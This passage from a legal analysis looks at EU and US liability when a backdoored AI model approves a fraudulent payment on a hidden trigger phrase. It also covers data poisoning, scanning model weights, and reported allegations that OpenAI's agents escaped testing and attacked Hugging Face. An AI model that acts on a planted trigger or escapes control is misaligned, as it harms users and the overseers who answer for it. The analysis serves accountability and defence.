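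If a router changed the answer, the provider's model was not defective. The user can claim compensation from the invoice firm and from the router's operator, whose service the firm chose to build into its product. In practice, the user may be able to find only the firm.

### From builder back to provider

If the firm pays the user $3,000, Article 14 allows it to seek the money from the provider, but "in accordance with national law", so the contract between the firm and the provider usually matters. Article 15 forbids contractual limits on liability only in relation to the injured person. The provider's cap of a year's fees therefore doesn't limit the user's claim, but it can still limit what the firm recovers.

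It therefore matters whom the victims sue. If 100 private users each lost $3,000, the provider would owe them the full $300,000 if they claimed from it directly. If they claimed from the invoice firm instead, the firm could recover at most $30,000 from the provider under a standard contract, and perhaps nothing if the contract excludes claims for lost data. Even when users sue the provider, it may try to recover the money from the firm under an indemnity, and the directive gives the firm little protection.

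The firm may also have trouble proving its case against the provider, because the rules on disclosure and presumptions are for people claiming compensation for their own damage. Article 5(2) may offer a way around this, because it lets someone who has taken over a victim's rights bring the victim's claim. If national law transfers the user's rights to the firm once it has compensated the user, the firm could argue that it can also use the disclosure and presumption rules. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this argument between two liable companies.

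Under Article 12(2), a software maker that qualifies as a micro or small enterprise can have the builder agree by contract to waive its right of recourse against the maker. A builder that uses a small developer's model should check for this clause, because the builder would then bear the whole loss even if the model caused it.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to prevent harm, while the Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it happens. The Act applies without national legislation. Its definition of "provider" is narrower than the one used in the rest of this report. Under Article 3(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A cloud company that only hosts another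 developer's model under that developer's name would not normally qualify. The invoice firm does qualify, because it sells the assistant as its own AI system. The company behind the underlying model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

Article 53(1)(b) requires that company to give builders documentation that lets them understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. This gives the invoice firm useful background but does little to reveal a backdoor, because the list doesn't include scan results and a developer could truthfully describe its web data without knowing that someone had poisoned it. Developers of open models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

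The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which covers the leading models. Their providers must test them, including with adversarial attacks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office (Article 55). The security duty is most relevant to insiders, because an engineer's ability to change weights unnoticed suggests that the model is poorly protected. Providers don't have to share any of these results with builders, so even if a provider reported a backdoor to the AI Office, a builder might learn about it only after the backdoor had been used to steal a payment.

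Article 15(5) of the AI Act explicitly mentions poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data or pre-trained components. This would be the most useful rule for the invoice firm, but paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even when the firm moves $400,000 at a time. The list does include assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the bank with the backdoored loan classifier would benefit from the rule.

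### When a builder takes on more duties

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, explains that when a builder uses a model off the shelf, the duties in Articles 53 to 55 stay with the model's provider. A builder that retrains the model heavily can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on old invoices would use far less. Hacker and Holweg would also consider whether the change introduces or increases a risk, and they argue that a builder who becomes the provider of a modified model should also count as its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

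They suggest keeping a copy of the original model to work out who caused a problem. If the original behaves well under standard tests, they consider it reasonable to blame the customisation. This reasoning is risky for backdoors, because the original could pass every standard test and still respond to the harvest phrase. The comparison becomes useful once investigators know the phrase and can try it on both versions.

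A builder can also become responsible for a high-risk system by changing a system's purpose (Article 25(1)). If the invoice firm bought a general assistant and turned it into a tool that decides whether individuals get credit, it would have to meet the high-risk rules itself, including those on protection against poisoning. Unlike an ordinary builder, it would then be entitled under Article 25(4) to a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply.

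The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the law entered into force. The table lists the current dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, and the start date of the Product Liability Directive.

| Date | What applies |
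|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | duties of general-purpose model providers, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | most other rules; the AI Office can enforce the duties of model providers |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products released from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

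The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, so builders still have little official guidance on what counts as adequate protection against poisoning.

The AI Office can now demand information and impose fines. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute mentions reports that the office has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their compliance. Victims don't receive the fines, but a breach can help them in court, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a defect if the missing protection was a mandatory product safety requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act would probably count as such a requirement for high-risk systems. It is less clear whether the duties of general-purpose model providers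 would.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Both companies and individuals could have used the directive to claim for any kind of loss that national law compensates, so it could have helped the business customer where the Product Liability Directive does not.

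*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a new law that also covers harm during testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

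Neither comparison quite fits the invoice case. The Product Liability Directive already covers the kind of harm an exploding charger causes, and from 9 December that includes harm from software, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Kokalari's answer has a bigger gap, because the AI Act gives the business customer no right to compensation. Her side's point about cost is reasonable, since a third set of rules would arrive before courts had applied the first two.

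The withdrawn proposal would also have been only a partial remedy. The business customer would still have had to prove that the provider was at fault. The court could then have presumed that this fault caused the model's output, but for a system that is not high-risk, only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal's right to obtain evidence was limited to high-risk systems, so the customer could not have used it to get the provider's records about the invoice model. The proposal also would not have provided compensation for losses that national law excludes. Germany's general negligence rule, section 823(1) of the Civil Code, protects rights such as health and property but does not cover purely financial loss. A German business customer would therefore probably have to rely on its contract with the invoice firm or prove that someone had harmed it deliberately.

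A stronger replacement would give companies and people with financial losses the same access to evidence that private users now have. This would deal with the main obstacle in a backdoor case without making providers liable for every bad payment.

### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

National courts are applying older law to AI. LG München I (2026), a judgment of a Munich regional court dated 28 May, concerned the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews linked two publishing companies to scams and "subscription traps". The publishers said Google's system had mixed them up with other businesses.

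Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites and was responsible only once someone had pointed out an obvious violation. The court instead treated the AI Overviews as Google's own content, so the legal protections for hosts and search engines didn't apply. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews use their own wording and include claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court banned most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also found that the AI Act did not govern the claim, because the Act only lets victims complain to a regulator, and does so in addition to other remedies.

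The ruling is only an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026), and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. The judges thought users understand that such summaries are drawn from other websites, and did not treat them as the search engine's own commercial statements (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

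Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) supports the Munich approach. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies could otherwise escape responsibility for mistakes by replacing employees with AI. The invoice firm would then be responsible for the word "approve" as if a clerk had written it. This rule is sensible for the firm's dealings with its customers, who chose the firm but not its model.

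The Munich ruling doesn't settle what the provider owes. Google both built the model and published the summaries, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. The publishers also asked the court to stop the statements, and German law doesn't require proof of fault for that, as it normally does for damages. Finally, the court was protecting a company's reputation, which German law recognises as a right, so its reasoning doesn't extend easily to a theft of $400,000.

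## United States law: negligence, product liability and the disputes of 2026

No US court appears to have decided a claim over a backdoored hosted model. The recent lawsuits over harm from AI mostly concern chatbots that allegedly hurt their users, or agents that broke into other companies' systems. A judge in the invoice case would have to apply older rules on negligence and defective products, which are mainly state law and vary by state. California's rules are the most useful example because Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law in their standard contracts with US customers.

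Under those rules, the private user who lost files would have a plausible claim. The business customer that lost $400,000 would have a weak claim against the provider, unless the provider took part in the theft. EU law makes a similar distinction between the two victims, but its limit comes from a directive, while the US limit comes mostly from court decisions.

### Why the larger loss is harder to claim

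In tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, US courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost income after a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court reasoned that if everyone who lost money could sue, there would be no sensible way to limit the claims.

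Courts make an exception for people with a special relationship to the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor took too long to renovate an airport building, and the California Supreme Court let a restaurant in the building sue for lost business. The contractor knew whose premises it was working on. A model provider usually doesn't know the customers of the builders who use its model, so the exception probably wouldn't help the business customer.

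A closer relationship could change that. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a ruling after a data breach at the hotel company Marriott that Accenture owed Marriott's customers a duty of care. Accenture had helped run the compromised security systems for years. A provider that helped build the payment assistant would be in a similar position, unlike one that only sold API access.

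The business customer's contract with the invoice firm also limits its claim in tort. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a homeowner could not sue his bank for carelessly handling his request to change his loan terms, because the claim arose from the loan contract. The business customer would likewise have to rely on its contract, which may also cap the firm's liability.

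The private user's claim depends on whether deleted files count as damaged property. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of computer programming as physical damage. But in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither ruling settles the question for a negligence claim.

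The user could bring a $3,000 claim against the invoice firm in a California small claims court, which hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500 without lawyers. But these courts don't let claimants demand documents from the other side before the hearing, so the user would learn little about the model.

### Taking the invoice through a negligence claim

If the court accepts that the loss is one it can compensate, the victim must still prove duty, breach and causation.

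Californians generally must take ordinary care not to injure others, but they don't have to protect strangers from criminals. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that this exemption is for people who did not create the danger. A provider that sells a model with a hidden trigger has helped create the danger, even if by accident, and so has a firm that lets the model release payments.

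To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose each of the firm's 500 phone calls about new bank details costs $5, or $2,500 a year. The calls are worth making if they would prevent a $400,000 theft at least once in 160 years. That is a low bar, and the firm would struggle to explain why it didn't make them.

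The same calculation applies to the provider. Suppose a scan of the weights costs $100,000 and catches 88 percent of backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did in its test with fixed sentences. If a backdoor would cost 1,000 firms $400,000 each, the scan is worth running even if only 1 model version in 3,500 has one. The detection rate for a payment trigger could be much lower, but the scan would still be worth its cost even if the risk of a backdoor were fairly small.

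A provider can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors don't scan either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

The claim can fail on causation even when the provider was plainly careless. The victim has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the loss. The victim can probably show this if the available scanners detect 88 percent of such backdoors. If they detect only 40 percent, the claim fails because a scan would probably have missed this backdoor, even though it may still have been worth running.

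The invoice victim may also not know which company to blame. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him to explain what happened. The victim could ask a court to treat the firm, the router and the provider the same way. The analogy is weak, because the hospital staff were treating one patient together, while these companies may never have dealt with one another directly.

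Providers could raise two other defenses. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson warns that the First Amendment may protect much of what models write, and that some services might qualify for Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content. But his analysis assumed that models don't take autonomous actions. A court is unlikely to treat a model's output of "approve" as protected speech when the word's only function is to trigger a payment.

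### Is a hosted model a product?

Under strict product liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness if a court accepted that the model is a product. The Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, defines a product as a tangible item or something people distribute and use in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a mushroom guide were not a product, although readers had relied on them and become seriously ill. The judges suggested that software might be a product.

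*Garcia v. Character Technologies* made that suggestion more concrete. Garcia sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot. Reason (2025) named her case and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which also concerns a teenager's suicide, as two that could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

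The invoice assistant fits this distinction well because the victims would be complaining about what the software did. The provider's best reply is that it sells a service, and strict product liability normally doesn't apply to services.

If the model is a product, it is also a component of the assistant. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the whole product defective. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims proceed against Google as an alleged supplier of the model behind the app. A model with a backdoor is defective before anyone builds on it, so the provider could be liable even if it did not work on the assistant. If a model without a backdoor had obeyed an ordinary prompt injection, the provider could more plausibly blame how the firm connected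 the model to the payment system.

The provider has another defence if the customer fine-tuned the model. IAPP notes that a vendor is less likely to be liable if its customer substantially modified the software, or if the defect came from the customer's specifications. Both points would count against the firm if it had fine-tuned the model on poisoned invoices.

Liability also depends on the type of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, however careful the maker was. A poisoned model arguably fits, since nobody at the provider wanted it to obey the harvest phrase. But every copy of the model has the same flaw, so the provider would call it a design defect. California's rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) can still help the victim in that case. Once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the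 design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule makes sense for a model that the victim can't inspect, because the maker has the records.

None of this recovers the $400,000, which is a purely financial loss. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), the California Supreme Court limited strict product liability to physical injury and property damage and left purely financial losses to contract and warranty law.

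### The four routes, and the thief's part in them

The provider will point out that a criminal caused the loss, since a third party's crime can break the chain of causation if nobody could have foreseen it. But the Restatement makes an exception where the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A backdoor is dangerous because someone may use it, so a thief's use of it should not excuse a provider that carelessly failed to look for one. A provider that had published warnings about poisoning would find it especially hard to call the attack unforeseeable. Anthropic, for example, took part in the study in which researchers planted a backdoor using 250 documents.

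If the provider planted the backdoor and worked with the thief, the rule on financial loss should not protect it. The customer could sue the provider for helping to take the money and could seek punitive damages. California allows punitive damages when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but that evidence would be hard to find.

If an engineer planted the backdoor, the provider is automatically liable only if the act fell within the scope of the engineer's job. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), a technician sexually assaulted a patient during an ultrasound examination. The California Supreme Court held that the hospital was not automatically liable, because the job had provided the opportunity for the assault but not the motive. A court could apply the same reasoning to an engineer who altered a model to steal. The user could still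 argue that the provider had carelessly let one person change the weights without review. That claim could cover the user's files but would probably fail for the stolen money.

If the training data was poisoned, the victim is left with claims for negligence or product liability. A strict product liability claim could succeed even if the developer had filtered its data carefully. If a router changed the model's answer, the model was not defective when it left the provider, so the victim's claims are against the router's operator and perhaps the firm that chose the router.

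When several defendants are liable, California lets the victim collect all of the financial damages from any one of them. Many other states limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault. If such a state also lets a jury assign 60 percent of the fault to an unknown thief, the victim might never recover that 60 percent of the damages.

| | Against the invoice firm | Against the provider |
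|---|---|---|
| Business customer, $400,000 | contract claim, subject to any cap | probably nothing, unless the provider took part in the theft |
| Private user, $3,000 | contract, negligence or product claim | negligence or product claim, if files count as property and, for strict liability, the model counts as a product |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The case concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers during testing. It does not involve a backdoor, and the agents needed no secret trigger.

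The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is a condition that harms a whole community, such as pollution. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

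Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, removed safeguards while testing the models, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. He says the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

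OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but his claim that other labs identified the same problem also supports Bonta's view that the danger was well known.

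The foreseeability argument would only partly apply to a backdoor. California says that OpenAI saw specific warning signs before the attack, but a provider whose model contains a rare trigger may have seen none. The argument would be strong against a provider that had received a report about the harvest phrase and done nothing.

The unfair competition law could also apply to a provider that advertised backdoor scans it had not run. The state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, but victims don't receive these penalties. A private claimant can generally recover only money that the defendant unfairly obtained from it. The invoice firm might get back some of its $30,000 in fees, but its customer would recover nothing because it never paid the provider.

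Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

Other plaintiffs have used product liability directly. An individual's suit from June, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), includes strict liability and negligence claims over defective design and failure to warn. Florida made both kinds of claim in a suit over ChatGPT's safety, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A ruling in either case on whether a model is a product could matter more to the invoice victims than the result of California's suit.

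### The Senate proposal on hacking by AI agents

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, two days after Hawley said he was planning it. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

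The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises its provisions. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

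The bill's standard for developers would change the law, because the existing Act lets some victims sue but expressly rules out claims over the negligent design of software. But the bill might not cover the invoice theft. The thief sent an invoice through the normal channel, and the assistant used permissions that the firm had given it, so a court might find that no hacking occurred. The deleted files look more like computer damage, but civil claims under the current Act usually require at least $5,000 in losses, and the user lost $3,000.

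At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. In the invoice case, the thief clearly acted with intent, so the problem is how to treat the companies that did not.

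Other proposals would reach further:

- The AI LEAD Act, from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary of the bill. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that states could keep stronger protections if these fit the bill's principles.
- The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would ease lawsuits by outsiders against the companies that develop AI, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation.
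- Senators were also discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether a hosted model is a product. Trahan's proposal is aimed at people who, like the business customer, have no contract with the developer. Neither bill would help with the $400,000, though, unless it allowed claims for purely financial loss.

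### AB 316 and federal attempts to override state law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the provider nor the invoice firm could therefore escape liability by arguing that the assistant made its own decision.

AB 316 doesn't create a new claim or help a victim prove one. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. In a backdoor case, a provider would most want to argue that a rogue engineer or a router was responsible, and it could still do so.

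The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a national framework that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In August 2026, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law on AI so far.

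If Congress did override state AI laws, the claims left to victims would depend on the wording. A law aimed only at rules written for AI could remove AB 316 but leave ordinary negligence and product liability in place. A broader law could also take away the private user's claim. The White House has instead secured a voluntary commitment to safety values, which AI executives signed in late September and Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reports. The commitment gives victims no claim, though a lawyer might use it as evidence of what a careful company should do.

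### Who should pay when a backdoor causes a loss?

The law professor Ryan Calo expects the present negligence system to continue. He told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Negligence law is also fair to a developer that searched properly for a backdoor and found nothing.

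However, the rule on financial loss removes much of this pressure. The scan in the earlier example was worth running at a risk of 1 in 3,500 because it could prevent $400 million in losses. If the provider has to pay only for private users' files, say $3,000 for each of 1,000 people, the scan saves it money only if the risk is above about 1 in 26. The victim also has to prove that the training was careless, and only the provider can examine the training.

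Strict liability for developers would put the cost on the company best able to search the weights and, if it trained the model, the training data. Hawley told the Senate hearing that agents are products, and that if one is made recklessly and causes significant damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". That standard is narrower than strict liability because it requires recklessness.

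Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, goes further and proposes treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however careful people are. Courts could then hold the company hosting a model and the company using it each liable for the full harm, without deciding what reasonable care requires. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to physical dangers rather than financial loss or stolen data.

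The comparison is useful for undetectable backdoors, because no amount of care removes that risk. It is weaker for the harvest phrase, because a phone call would have prevented the harm. If only developers were strictly liable, the invoice firm would have little reason to make that call. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, since a developer should not have to pay when a router changed the answer. A small developer, or an anonymous one like the hypothetical developer BEAT describes, might have no money to pay damages.

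Making the deployer strictly liable solves more of the victim's problems. The customer knows who the invoice firm is and can show that its assistant approved the payment, without having to find out why. The firm can also prevent the theft most cheaply. However, it would pay for defects it could not have found, and then recover at most $30,000 from the provider under a standard contract. A small firm might go bankrupt after the first claim, leaving later victims with nothing.

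Shared liability is meant to address both problems. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Under one version, the firm would pay its customer first and could then recover the provider's share from the provider, and no contract could cap the amount recovered. Both companies would have to carry insurance.

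Insurers could also make cover depend on precautions, such as a scan report from the provider and a phone check by the firm. But one backdoor could cause losses at 1,000 firms in the same week, and an ordinary insurer may refuse to cover that. The US nuclear industry handles rare, very large losses under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Model providers could set up a similar fund, although they would have to agree on contributions without reliable figures on how common backdoors are.

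| Proposal | Who has most reason to prevent the harm | What the victim must prove | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for carelessness | any company that a victim could show was careless | carelessness, and that it caused the loss | the careless company, but nobody if all were careful |
| Strict liability for developers | the developer | that the model was defective and caused the loss | large developers, but perhaps not small ones |
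| Strict liability for deployers | the builder | that the assistant caused the loss | the builder, until it runs out of money |
| Shared liability with insurance | builder and provider | that the assistant caused the loss; the companies then argue over shares | insurers, with a fund for very large losses |

For the invoice theft, shared liability does best on all three tests. The customer could claim from the company it dealt with, the firm would have a reason to make phone calls, and the provider would have a reason to scan. The main weakness is that liability would have to be divided, and the firm would still need the provider's records to prove what went wrong. A law could reduce this problem by presuming the provider responsible for a model defect unless it produced its logs, scan results and a copy of the weights for an independent expert to test.
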